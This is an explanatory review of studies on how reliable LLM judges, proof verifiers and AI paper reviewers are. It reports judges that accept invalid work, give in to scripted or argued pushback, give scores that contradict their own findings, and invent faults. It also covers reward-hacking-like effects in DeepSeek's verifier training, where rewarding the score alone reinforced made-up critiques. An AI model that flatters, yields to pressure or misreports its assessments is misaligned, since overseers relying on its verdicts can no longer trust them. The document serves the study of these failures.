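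### Accepting valid work and rejecting invalid work

Jain and colleagues studied feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from 69 assignments and measured rates close to those of the judge in the running example above. Fourteen LLMs each wrote comments on the programs, and each then validated the comments from all fourteen, including its own.

Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models, and the share they judged valid ranged from 86.5% for GPT-4 to 95.4% for Claude 3 Opus. Measured against these labels, most validators accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones.

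Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at catching invalid comments, with a TNR of 53.5%, but it had the lowest TPR, at 83.8%. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 75 of them invalid, a judge with these rates would catch 40 invalid outputs instead of 19. It would also reject 150 valid outputs instead of 37, and the pass rate would be 81% when the true share of valid work is 92.5%. Such a judge might suit a team that has people to review every rejection, but it would be a poor choice for a script that discards rejected work automatically.

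The choice of validator greatly affected how good a model appeared. Estimates of the share of valid comments from Qwen Coder Plus ranged from 75.2% to 97.6% depending on the validator, while the human estimate was 92.8%. A high Chatbot Arena rating did not guarantee that a model would reject invalid comments.

The task itself may explain part of the difficulty. A comment can correctly identify the student's mistake but suggest a fix that does not work, so a validator has to check both the diagnosis and the fix. It also has to distinguish what the student meant the program to do from what it does.

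The study covers one kind of work, and its models date from 2023 to 2025. Newer models are much better at a related task. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.49 for GPT-4.1, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. But these judges had to pick the better of two answers, so they could not fail by accepting everything, as most of the validators of programming feedback did. In the chess study described earlier, GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, assessed claims one at a time, and its acceptances were still unreliable. It therefore seems unsafe to assume that models that are better at comparing two answers no longer tend to accept false ones.

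### Replacing a judge with a stronger one

A larger or newer model is not always a better judge. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. They tested each step from one model to the next on four datasets.

Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size brought a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it did so on two of the four datasets. One was LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges, where accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 68% on LLMBar, but on PandaLM, a broader set of pairs, it did no better than the smallest model (77% against 78%). No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before.

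Stronger judges were less biased. On LLMBar, the smallest Qwen3 changed 32% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, and the MiniMax models changed 12–15%. The measured bias from padding an answer with harmless filler also fell from 0.55 to about 0.13 with stronger judges.

Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for length in any of their 21 judges. The correlation between a reply's extra length and the verdict was always below 0.011. MiniMax M2.7 appears in both studies but shows the bias only in the other one, which padded replies with text that contributed nothing. Norman and colleagues used the natural differences in length between replies. A judge may therefore show no length bias on ordinary replies and still be swayed by padding.

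### When the reference contradicts what the judge has learned

A judge that agrees with a reference answer may be following the reference, or it may already have known the answer. To distinguish these, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with false ones. For a question about a goalkeeper, the reference might change from Gianluigi Buffon to another famous goalkeeper, or to an unrelated person. They then wrote one candidate answer to match each reference. The judge was told to grade by the reference, so it should accept the answer that matched the reference it was given and reject the other. A judge that guessed would be right 50% of the time.

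The table shows the accuracy of five of the thirteen judges when the false reference was a random answer of the same type. SciQ contains science questions, and PopQA contains mostly questions about who did something.

| Judge | SciQ, true reference | SciQ, false reference | PopQA, true reference | PopQA, false reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.7% | 97.8% |
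| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 98.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 99.5% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 99.2% | 85.7% |

Most of the errors came from judges rejecting answers that matched the false reference, which count as false alarms under the task's rules. But false alarms alone can't explain Llama's accuracy of only 36.2%. Even if Llama had rejected every matching answer, it must also have accepted more than a quarter of the answers that contradicted the reference.

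In a further test, Lee, Hwang and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered incorrectly and used its wrong answer as the reference. Its grading accuracy was almost the same as with the true reference. This suggests that the judges could follow the grading instructions but often failed to when the reference conflicted with what they had learned in training. False references lowered accuracy more when they were famous names than when they were obscure ones. Asking the judge to reason step by step, showing it examples and giving it more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

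Larger models did not consistently do better either, but the two reasoning models in the table lost far fewer points than the rest. GPT-5 lost at most three points on any of the four datasets, so not all capable judges have this weakness.

Whether this behaviour is a fault depends on the judge's purpose. A judge that refuses to credit a false answer is factually correct and may reveal a mistake in the answer key. The same refusal is an error if the key reflects events after the model's training, a company's own rules or a fictional setting. The experiment also suggests caution about results such as those in *Judge's Verdict*, because a judge that shows good agreement on familiar facts may not follow a reference containing unfamiliar ones.

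### Planted faults and harmless changes

Dev and colleagues' Judge Reliability Harness automates many tests of this kind. It has a language model produce altered copies of graded work. Some alterations reverse the correct verdict, for example by making a reply clearly violate the rubric. Others change only spacing, wording or length and should not affect the score. A person can review the copies before they go to the judge.

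The RAND team used the harness to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about the misuse of AI in national security and public safety, the four judges gave the correct verdict on an average of only 50% of the reversed replies, with a range of 30% to 70%. On HarmBench, the average was 63%. Each test used about ten original items, so a true rate of 75% could produce a result of 50% by chance.

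The team also reports that changes in layout reduced reliability more than paraphrasing did. This finding is less certain than it looks, because the harness counts a failure whenever a judge doesn't give the expected mark, even if the judge would also have missed it on the original. On school essays marked from 1 to 6, the judges gave the expected mark to 35–52% of the reformatted essays and to only 37.5% of unchanged copies. Most of the failures on the essays may therefore have nothing to do with layout.

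A second set of tests used 16 transcripts of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) responding to harmful requests. The researchers edited each transcript into two versions, one that violated the rubric and one that satisfied it. Claude Opus 4.5 missed the violation in five of the 16 transcripts, while the other three judges missed two each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged four of the 16 acceptable transcripts, while the others wrongly flagged one each. A difference of three transcripts is too small to rank the models, but it shows that two judges with the same overall accuracy (81% for both Claude and Gemini) can make very different mistakes.

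This test used Opus 4.5 in place of Sonnet 4.5 because, in preliminary runs, Sonnet 4.5 often returned a score that did not fit its written reasoning. In those cases, a person who read only the reasoning would have misjudged the recorded score.

### Repeating the question and reversing the order

The simplest test of a judge is to ask it the same question more than once. Norman and colleagues put each item to 17 of their judges three to five times, using settings that minimize randomness. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, the judges averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. They also cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at the least random setting, but as little as 70% of the time at a common, more random one.

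A judge can be consistent without being accurate. Qwen3 8B, a small model, was the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, with a score of 0.99. It was also the most biased by position, and the reply in the place it favoured won about 69% of the time rather than the 50% expected without bias. On JudgeBench it reversed 37% of its verdicts when the answers changed places, and its kappa was only 0.29. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed about 2% of theirs.

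Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs of one judge also helps little. Yang and colleagues tested this on LLMBar with the smallest Qwen3 model. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one verdict per item, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

### Verdicts under pushback

A judge may give a stable verdict and still abandon it when someone objects. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tests for this with its Wiggle Framework. Nine models assessed borderline items from six datasets, on questions such as whether content was unsafe or toxic and whether an AI had written a text. The researchers recorded each model's first verdict and then tried to change it.

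Harmless changes, such as repeating the request, adding random characters or reordering arguments, altered 2–9% of verdicts. The researchers then challenged the judges over ten turns with scripted replies. These ranged in strength from an expression of doubt to a false claim that three independent reviewers all disagreed, and others offered a counterargument or claimed expert authority. In the last test, another language model improvised arguments against the verdict.

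According to the paper's summary, the judges changed 25–71% of their verdicts under scripted pushback and 62–91% when the other model argued with them. The effect depended heavily on the tactic, the task and the scale. A scripted counterargument overturned only 2% of ratings on one safety task with a five-point scale, where only moves of about two points or more counted as overturned. The false claim about three reviewers overturned 71% of yes-or-no verdicts on whether AI wrote a text, which is hard to tell from style alone.

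A judge's stability under harmless changes poorly predicted its stability under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the smallest share of its verdicts in the first test, 2%, but changed 44% under sustained pressure.

Pushback made verdicts less accurate overall. Where the datasets had correct labels, 56–63% of the changes under scripted pushback moved away from the label, as did 70% of those under improvised arguments. If a judge is right on 60% of difficult yes-or-no items and changes its verdicts at random, 60% of the changes will be from right to wrong. The scripted results are therefore roughly what one would expect if judges gave way whether or not the objection was correct, and the loss of accuracy does not mean that objections steer judges towards false answers.

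Grok 4.1 Reasoning and two Gemini 3 models were the only judges that ran with reasoning switched on, and they kept the largest share of their verdicts, about 80% on average. Grok 4.1 without reasoning kept 65%. Only the two versions of Grok 4.1 are close to directly comparable, but reasoning models also did better in the tests with false references.

Several features of the study limit how far its results apply to ordinary grading. The researchers deliberately chose difficult items. On an unfiltered sample from one dataset, the rates under scripted pushback were 5 to 13 points lower, though the rate with an improvising opponent hardly changed. They did not test people, who also change their minds under pressure. Most LLM judges give one verdict and never receive a reply, so the results matter most for systems that let someone contest a decision, such as an automated appeal against the removal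 of a post.

The study also found that verdicts were most likely to change on items where the nine judges had initially disagreed. This disagreement predicted instability better than repeatedly asking one judge the same question, with an average correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.42.

### From test items to real work

Benchmarks usually contain a far higher proportion of faults than real work does, which makes a judge's rejections look more trustworthy than they would be in practice. In the RAND test on agents, GPT-4o caught 14 of 16 planted violations and wrongly flagged one of 16 acceptable transcripts, so 14 of its 15 rejections were right. If it kept those rates on 1,000 real transcripts, of which 20 contained a violation, it would catch about 17 or 18 of the violations and wrongly flag about 61 acceptable transcripts, so fewer than a quarter of its rejections would be right.

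The rates may not carry over to real faults either. Planted faults are limited to what a researcher, or more often a language model, could think of and insert. The model that edited the RAND transcripts often could not write a convincing violation, partly because of its safety training, and people had to revise 14 of the 16. Real faults may be subtler, or of a kind that nobody thought to plant. In the programming feedback study, the invalid comments came from models doing their normal work, so its low TNR is more relevant to practice than most results from planted errors. However, that result covers only one task and the mistakes of those six models.

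A fixed benchmark also tests a judge in one configuration. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt and switched off or restricted reasoning where they could, to make the judges' results comparable. A deployed judge with reasoning switched on might do better than it did in their study. It might also change without notice, because companies sometimes update the models behind their services. A developer who relies on such a service would need to repeat the measurement periodically, on samples of the work the judge is currently grading.

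## Experiments on critiques: do the faults that judges report exist?

Benchmarks that compare only a judge's verdicts with human labels give full credit when the judge rejects bad work for an invented reason. Training methods that reward only the verdict reinforce this behaviour.

DeepSeek encountered this problem when it trained a language model to check mathematical proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that reads a problem and a proof in ordinary language, without a reference solution. The verifier lists any faults it finds, then scores the proof: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its overall logic is sound but it has minor errors or omits details, and 0 if it has a fatal error.

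### Rewarding the score alone

The team collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a random sample of them. It then trained the verifier by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward. At first the reward was

reward = format × score accuracy

The format term is 1 if the response contains an evaluation and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. Score accuracy is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the expert's.

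The reward in this formula does not depend on whether the reported faults exist. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0 because it assumes its own conclusion. A verifier that also gives 0 earns the full reward, even if the only fault it reports is a division by zero that appears nowhere in the proof.

Shao and colleagues therefore added meta-verification of the reported faults. Experts read the first verifier's analyses and rated each one 0, 0.5 or 1. The team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to list the problems in an analysis and then predict the expert's rating. It used the meta-verifier's rating as a third term when it trained the verifier further:

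reward = format × score accuracy × meta-score

The table shows the effect on the circular proof, assuming that the meta-verifier rates each analysis sensibly.

| The verifier's response | Meta-score | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0 and names the circular step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives 0 and names a division by zero that is not there | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives 0.5 and calls the circular step a minor slip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

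Because the terms are multiplied, an accurate score cannot make up for an invented fault. But the meta-verifier's training still had the original weakness, because its reward depended on the format and the rating, and no third model checked whether the problems it listed were real.

### A rise measured by the meta-verifier

On proofs set aside for validation, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. Someone measuring only score accuracy would therefore not have noticed that the analyses had been poor or that they had improved.

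The meta-verifier produced both quality figures. The team had trained the verifier to earn high ratings from the meta-verifier, so part of the rise may come from analyses that the meta-verifier wrongly approves. Shao and colleagues do not report expert ratings of analyses from before and after that training, which would have shown how much of the improvement was real.

The figures also don't give a rate of invented faults. An average of 0.85 could mean that 15% of the analyses were worthless or that 30% were half right, and an analysis can lose marks for exaggerating a real fault as well as for inventing one.

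### Labelling proofs without people

As DeepSeek's proof-writing model improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. Shao and colleagues then automated the labelling of new proofs:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times, independently.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the model makes several meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
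3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score. If no reported fault survives the check, the proof receives 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

This procedure replaced human annotation entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues argue that it can work because repeated attempts are more likely to catch a real fault, and because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one.

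A hypothetical example shows why the procedure needs both repeated checking and meta-verification. If a verifier notices a certain flaw in a quarter of its attempts, eight independent attempts will catch it 90% of the time. But if it also invents a fault in 5% of its analyses of correct proofs, eight attempts will produce at least one invented fault for about a third of those proofs. Without meta-verification to remove these faults, repeated checking would mark down many correct proofs.

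Meta-verification offers no similar protection against missed faults, because it checks only the faults that the verifier reported. A flawed proof receives a score of 1 if the verifier overlooks the flaw every time, and repeated attempts by the same model are likely to miss the same flaws.

DeepSeek's procedure is the strongest case so far that critiques need less human checking. Experts who graded the resulting model's best proofs found that it had solved five of the six problems in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The proofs of the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 of the model's own checks.

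These results show that the automated labels were good enough to train a strong model, but they do not measure how often the labels were wrong. On that, Shao and colleagues say only that quality checks found the labels aligned well with expert judgments. They give no sample size or agreement rate, and they do not distinguish between marking down correct proofs and passing flawed ones. Human experts were also essential earlier, when they scored the first proofs and rated the analyses that trained the meta-verifier.

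### Comparing reasons with experts' notes

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more open test of critiques. It uses 888 proofs written by language models, at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral examinations. Experts analysed each proof from beginning to end, distinguished fatal errors from ones that a small correction would repair, and recorded the step where the first fatal error occurred.

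Eleven models then judged the proofs and explained their verdicts. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each explanation with the experts' notes, and its assessments agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time. Its task was easier than that of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which had no such notes when deciding whether a fault existed.

The table gives the results for five of the judges. The last column counts a rejection of an invalid proof only if the reasons were also sound.

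| Judge | TPR | TNR, verdict only | TNR, verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Across all eleven models, the average TNR fell by 12.3 points, from about 57% to 45%, so roughly a fifth of the correct rejections had inadequate reasons. Only some of these reasons would have been invented faults, since an explanation could also point to the wrong step, or name a small slip and miss the fatal error. Claude Opus 4.8's TNR fell by only three points, because it rejected few invalid proofs and usually had good reasons when it did.

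These rates probably overstate how often judges fail on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues discarded easy proofs and kept those on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts had disagreed.

In this test, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. For example, it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. Such an omission is in the proof, so a person who checked only whether it existed would wrongly uphold the rejection. In meta-verification, checking whether a fault justifies the score is therefore as important as checking whether the fault exists.

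Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier in two ways. When they rewarded only the verdict, it rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs in a held-out set. When the reward also depended on how well its reasons matched the experts' notes, it rejected 72.1%, and its TPR hardly changed (65.5% and 66.1%). This suggests that training for sound reasons can improve verdicts, although DeepSeek saw no such gain. But the held-out set had only 94 proofs, so if about half were invalid, the difference is two or three proofs.

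The finished verifier accepted 79.4% of valid proofs and rejected 85.0% of invalid ones, compared with 63.2% and 80.0% for GPT-5.5 on the same set. It relied on about 2,000 expert annotations, and it accepted a proof only if eight separate passes all found it correct. Its improvement required a lot of human labelling, but is better documented than DeepSeek's results, which support using less.

### Faults reported in correct work

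The most direct test for false alarms is to give a judge work that contains no faults. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested three models from 2025 on 450 solutions to mathematics problems in which people had marked every step as correct. Each model had to name the first step that did not follow, or report that there was none. GPT-4.1 reported a faulty step in 55% of the solutions, DeepSeek-V3.1 in 49% and o4-mini in 40%.

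The same models did better when they saw one step and those before it, and only had to decide whether that step followed. They objected to 11%, 30% and 10% of the correct steps. The full solutions had a median of 13 steps, which gave the models more chances to object, and asking them to name a step may have suggested that one was wrong. Some of the human labels may also be mistaken, but probably too few to explain false alarms in about half the solutions.

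Mittal and Arike then replaced one step in each solution with a plausible but illogical version. The judges reported a fault in 88–94% of the altered solutions but named the altered step in only 56–68%. When they reported a fault, they named the wrong step about 28–37% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers were on average about four steps away from the altered one, so they were not all near misses. Scoring the judges only on whether they noticed a fault would have counted all of these wrong answers as correct.

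The judges were also too lenient about missing steps. When the researchers deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of the solutions, the judges still gave an average of about 3 out of 4 for completeness. This part of the study is weaker evidence than the tests with known errors because GPT-4.1 supplied the reference scores.

Newer models may report fewer faults in correct work. The eleven judges in Kong and colleagues' test, most of them from 2026, rejected 4% to 33% of valid proofs, even though the proofs were harder. The task may explain part of the difference, since those judges had to decide whether a whole proof was valid and could overlook small errors.

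*CAPE* (Ball, 2025) describes a method from the company Superficial Labs for training models to meet written requirements. Some requirements, such as logical validity, need a language model as verifier. A meta-verifier then rates each fault the verifier reports and discards those rated below a threshold. Ball reports that verifiers invented faults 19% of the time without this step and 4% of the time with it.

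The fall in the rate of invented faults from 19% to 4% is weak support for meta-verification. Ball gives no sample or test set for these rates and does not say who or what decided that a fault was invented. His phrase "of the time" could refer to reported faults or to whole analyses. He also does not report how many real faults the meta-verifier discarded, and a filter that discarded every fault would bring the rate to zero. CAPE reports that its verifiers' scores correlated with expert judgments at 0.84 to 0.87, but a verifier can give the right score while reporting invented faults. Ball recommends adding human review where the stakes are high.

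Faults in code can be easier to confirm because a program can demonstrate them. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), two scorers checked 50 randomly chosen faults reported by AI systems, and neither found a false report, though 17 of the 50 reports came without a runnable program.

### Reasons that change with a label

An experiment in *Faithful or Fabricated?* tested whether a judge's verdict depends on irrelevant labels rather than on the reasons it gives. Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, compared pairs of summaries. The same language model had written both summaries in a pair as paraphrases of each other, so neither should have been preferred.

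The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as produced by a traditional method. After the judge gave its verdict, they swapped the labels and told it that the new ones were correct. A judge that relied on the texts would have no reason to change its verdict. The table shows how often each judge did so under three sets of instructions.

| Judge | Verdict with a brief explanation | Criteria first | Evidence first |
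|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr 7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

Under the second set of instructions, the judge considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. Under the third, it first wrote notes on these criteria with quotations from the texts. It could not change the notes afterwards, and it had to base its scores on them. (Software can check whether such quotations are genuine, but this experiment tested only the order of work.)

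Writing the evidence first clearly made the verdicts more stable, but much of that stability may come from judges declaring ties more often. Judges that wrote the evidence first called 82–94% of the unlabelled pairs a tie, while judges that gave only a brief explanation almost never did. A tie was the right answer here, but this tendency would be a fault if one summary were better.

The high rates in the first two columns may also overstate the effect of the labels. The experiment had no condition that asked the judge again with the same labels, so some judges may have changed their verdicts because being asked again suggested that the first verdict was wrong. When the researchers showed misleading labels from the start, the judges that gave brief explanations hardly moved towards the summary that the labels favoured, which is hard to reconcile with strong reliance on labels.

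Irrelevant features can also enter the reasons judges give. In a further test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. With brief explanations, the share of verdicts for the padded summary rose by 4–11 percentage points, and 30–55% of the explanations used language that suited the padding, such as praise for detail. Asking for criteria first increased both effects, to 9–14 points and 48–70%, so a more structured explanation is not necessarily more faithful. Asking for evidence first reduced them to at most 2 points and 15–26%.

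The measures of the explanations are rough because they depend on an automated comparison of meanings, and one of them seems implausible. When the labels changed but the verdict did not, the explanations reportedly shifted by 0.75–0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the paper's formula, the two explanations would have to be nearly opposite in meaning to differ that much. The study also gives no confidence intervals and included no large models, so its percentages should not be applied to current commercial judges.

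### Elaborate critiques that overlook the main fault

Larger models can write detailed critiques that overlook a decisive problem. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored texts that 32 models wrote for 100 writing tasks. The study used eleven settings for the randomness of the output, which gave 105,600 evaluations in total.

One text, an investor pitch for an education company in China, forecast rapid growth from after-school tutoring. Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 9.3, and both praised its formatting, professional tone and growth figures. Neither mentioned that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021.

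The researchers then had each judge write down its knowledge of the subject and which superficial features might bias its score, before drawing up its own scoring guide and applying it. Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and now cited the ban and contradictions in the financial projections. GPT-5.1 gave 3.7. Gemini stayed at 9.9 and praised the pitch for turning policy constraints into a competitive advantage.

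The judges agreed less under the new procedure. The average correlation between their scores fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for texts by DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.67 to 0.53 for texts by Qwen3-235B. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* interprets this as evidence that the judges had agreed largely because they rewarded the same surface features, such as fluency, length and a confident tone.

But the new procedure also gave each judge a different scoring guide, and judges that measure different things will agree less. The paper's follow-up test suggests that this effect is large. With separate guides, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.25 for the two models' texts. When the judges kept their own criteria but used the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity), the correlations rose to 0.54 and 0.70.

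The researchers point out that their procedure increased agreement on educational and academic writing by at most 0.27 and slightly reduced it on literature. They argue that random noise would have lowered agreement everywhere. This is a fair argument against noise, but it does not rule out the effect of separate guides, since judges may write more similar guides in fields with established standards.

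The study had no human scores, so it cannot show which procedure was more accurate. It gives convincing examples of detailed praise for seriously flawed work, but it does not show how much of the judges' agreement depends on surface features.

In another of the paper's examples, Gemini gave a piece of creative writing 9.7 for its "exceptional thematic synthesis". Claude gave the same piece 3.0 because it was an outline, not the story the task required. Reading the text would settle the disagreement, but someone who read only Gemini's critique would have no reason to suspect a problem.

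### Scores that ignore the findings

A judge can also find a real fault and describe it correctly but leave it out of the score. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing research as structured packages of claims, code, results and failed attempts. Liu, Pei and colleagues built an AI auditor that reads a package, lists its faults by severity and scores it from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

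To test the auditor, they planted one fault of each of five kinds in 23 packages, or 115 faults in all.

| Planted fault | Found |
|---|---|
| A claim that cites a non-existent experiment | 23 of 23 |
| A claim far broader than its evidence | 23 of 23 |
| A claim for an approach that the package records as a failure | 23 of 23 |
| A claim with no statement of what would disprove it | 21 of 23 |
| An experiment that supports no existing claim | 5 of 23 |

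The auditor missed most of the unattached experiments because it worked through the package claim by claim and never looked for experiments that no claim mentioned. It did impressively on the other four kinds, but a finding counted as correct if it named the affected part of the package, even if the objection was wrong. Liu and colleagues also did not count the false alarms among the auditor's other findings.

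The scores were much less reliable than the findings. In 22 packages, the auditor classed the claim for a failed approach as a critical fault. Its instructions required a score of 1 or 2 on the relevant quality for such a fault, but it gave 3 or 4 every time. A script that read only the scores would have treated these packages as acceptable on that point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar mismatch between findings and scores in the RAND tests.

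Liu and colleagues suggest calculating the score from the list of findings instead of asking the auditor for a separate number. This would make the score consistent with the critique, but an invented fault would automatically lower it, so somebody would still have to confirm the findings first.

### Using a judge's reasons to check its verdict

Reading a judge's reasons is a sound way to check a rejection if the reader looks for each reported fault in the work and decides whether it matters. A proof that assumes its own conclusion is invalid, whatever caused the judge to reject it. The experiments with irrelevant labels do not weaken this use of reasons, but they show that a person cannot safely infer from good reasons in one case how the judge will treat the next.

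Reading a judge's reasons without the work it graded is much less useful, because the reasons can fit a wrong verdict as well as a right one, as in Mikhailov and colleagues' study.

A rejection can be correct even when the judge's reasons for it are bad. Suppose GPT-5.5 judges 100 valid and 100 invalid proofs at the rates that Kong and colleagues measured. It would reject 21 of the valid proofs and 73 of the invalid ones, giving inadequate reasons for 18 of those 73. A person who reversed every rejection with inadequate reasons could correct all 21 wrong rejections but would also accept 18 invalid proofs. When a reported fault is absent or trivial, the reader therefore has to re-examine the work before changing the verdict.

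GPT-5.5 would also accept 27 of the invalid proofs. An acceptance usually includes no reported fault to look up, just a claim that the steps are sound, so a person has to check the proof itself to test that claim.

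## Studies of AI reviewers of scientific papers and code

A peer review of a scientific paper consists largely of criticisms. Authors dispute many of them, but a disputed criticism is not necessarily false. For example, "The paper never tests the method on open-source models" is false if the paper reports such a test, but "The paper should test more open-source models" is a judgement, which may be fair even if the authors disagree with it. Studies of reviewers separate false statements from judgements in different ways, which is one reason their error counts differ so widely.

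### One AI review for every paper

The first conference-wide trial of AI reviews took place at AAAI-26, a large AI conference that reviewed its submissions between August and November 2025. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of the 22,977 papers in the full review phase received one AI review, labelled as such, and at least two human reviews. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

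OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the reviews in stages:

1. It received the paper as a PDF and as converted text, because in early trials it had misread equations and tables in the PDF.
2. It made five separate passes over the paper, on the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code in two of the passes and search the web in one.
3. It merged its findings into a draft.
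4. It reread the draft against the paper and listed unsupported claims, factual problems and incomplete citations.
5. It revised the draft.

The batch took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper. The fourth step is a form of meta-verification, but the model was checking its own work, so it may have repeated its misreadings.

Biswas and colleagues tested the system on published papers in which another model had planted 783 errors, one at a time. The system caught 64% of them, while a single prompt to write a review caught 43%. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors of significance (45%), such as a distorted account of earlier work. The pass for significance had caught 53% of the significance errors, so some correct findings were lost when the model merged its notes. The test included no unaltered papers, so it could not measure false alarms.

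### What authors and reviewers thought

Authors and committee members could rate each review by scoring their agreement with a series of statements from −2 to 2. They returned 5,834 questionnaires, 2,009 of them about AI reviews. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of the nine criteria and worse on the other three. The table gives the largest differences in favour of AI reviews and all three in favour of human reviews.

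| Criterion | Better rated | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors in the paper | AI | 0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | AI | 0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | AI | 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | AI | 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | AI | 0.48 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | Human | 0.38 |
| Not making technical errors in the review | Human | 0.22 |
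| Not making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human | 0.11 |

Respondents therefore thought that AI reviews found more errors but also made more of their own. This is plausible, since a long and technical review has more chances to catch errors and to make them. The complaint about minor issues concerns emphasis rather than accuracy, because an accurate criticism can still get more space than it deserves.

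The size of these differences is uncertain because different people rated the two kinds of review. Authors supplied 65% of the questionnaires about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, and authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Respondents also chose whether to take part and knew which reviews came from a model. Their answers are opinions about accuracy, and nobody checked the reviews' claims against the papers.

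Committee members saw the two kinds of review as complementary. About 47% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

### A citation check and a screen without the papers

Biswas and colleagues checked for invented references in a random sample of 100 of the AI reviews. They ran the 1,356 citations through GPTZero, a commercial checker, which accepted 1,346, marked eight as uncertain and called two fake. The researchers then looked up the ten doubtful citations and found that all ten works existed. The only mistake among them was a paper listed under the wrong venue.

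This is a strong result, and the system's web search and its instruction to cite only published work probably helped. But the check established only that the cited works exist. A review can cite a real paper for a result it does not contain, or wrongly claim that the submission ignored it, and a citation checker would miss both errors.

A second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, screened all the reviews before release. It checked for offensive language, signs of bias, missing sections and details that revealed an author's identity, and rated each review's apparent effort and quality. People then inspected every review it flagged. The screening found several papers that broke the anonymity rules and a few with possible ethical problems, such as violations of software licences.

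The screening model never received the papers, so its quality ratings could only reflect how a review read. It could not detect a false claim about a paper, such as an objection that the paper lacked a comparison it actually included. It also could not detect serious errors in a paper that the review had missed.

### Conflicting counts of false claims

The guidelines of ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, state that "Reviews that feature false claims are a code of ethics violation," according to *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026). ICML, another leading conference, banned reviewers from using language models in 2025 but allowed them in 2026 to use the models to edit and clarify their reviews.

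Duarte and colleagues built a tool to detect AI-written reviews and tested whether false claims could help identify them. They had four models review 30 papers submitted to ICLR in 2021, before chatbots could have written the human reviews. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checked each claim in the human and AI reviews against the paper. It found an average of 0.32 false claims per human review, compared with 0.03 per review by DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.17 per review by Qwen3-235B, the least accurate of the four models.

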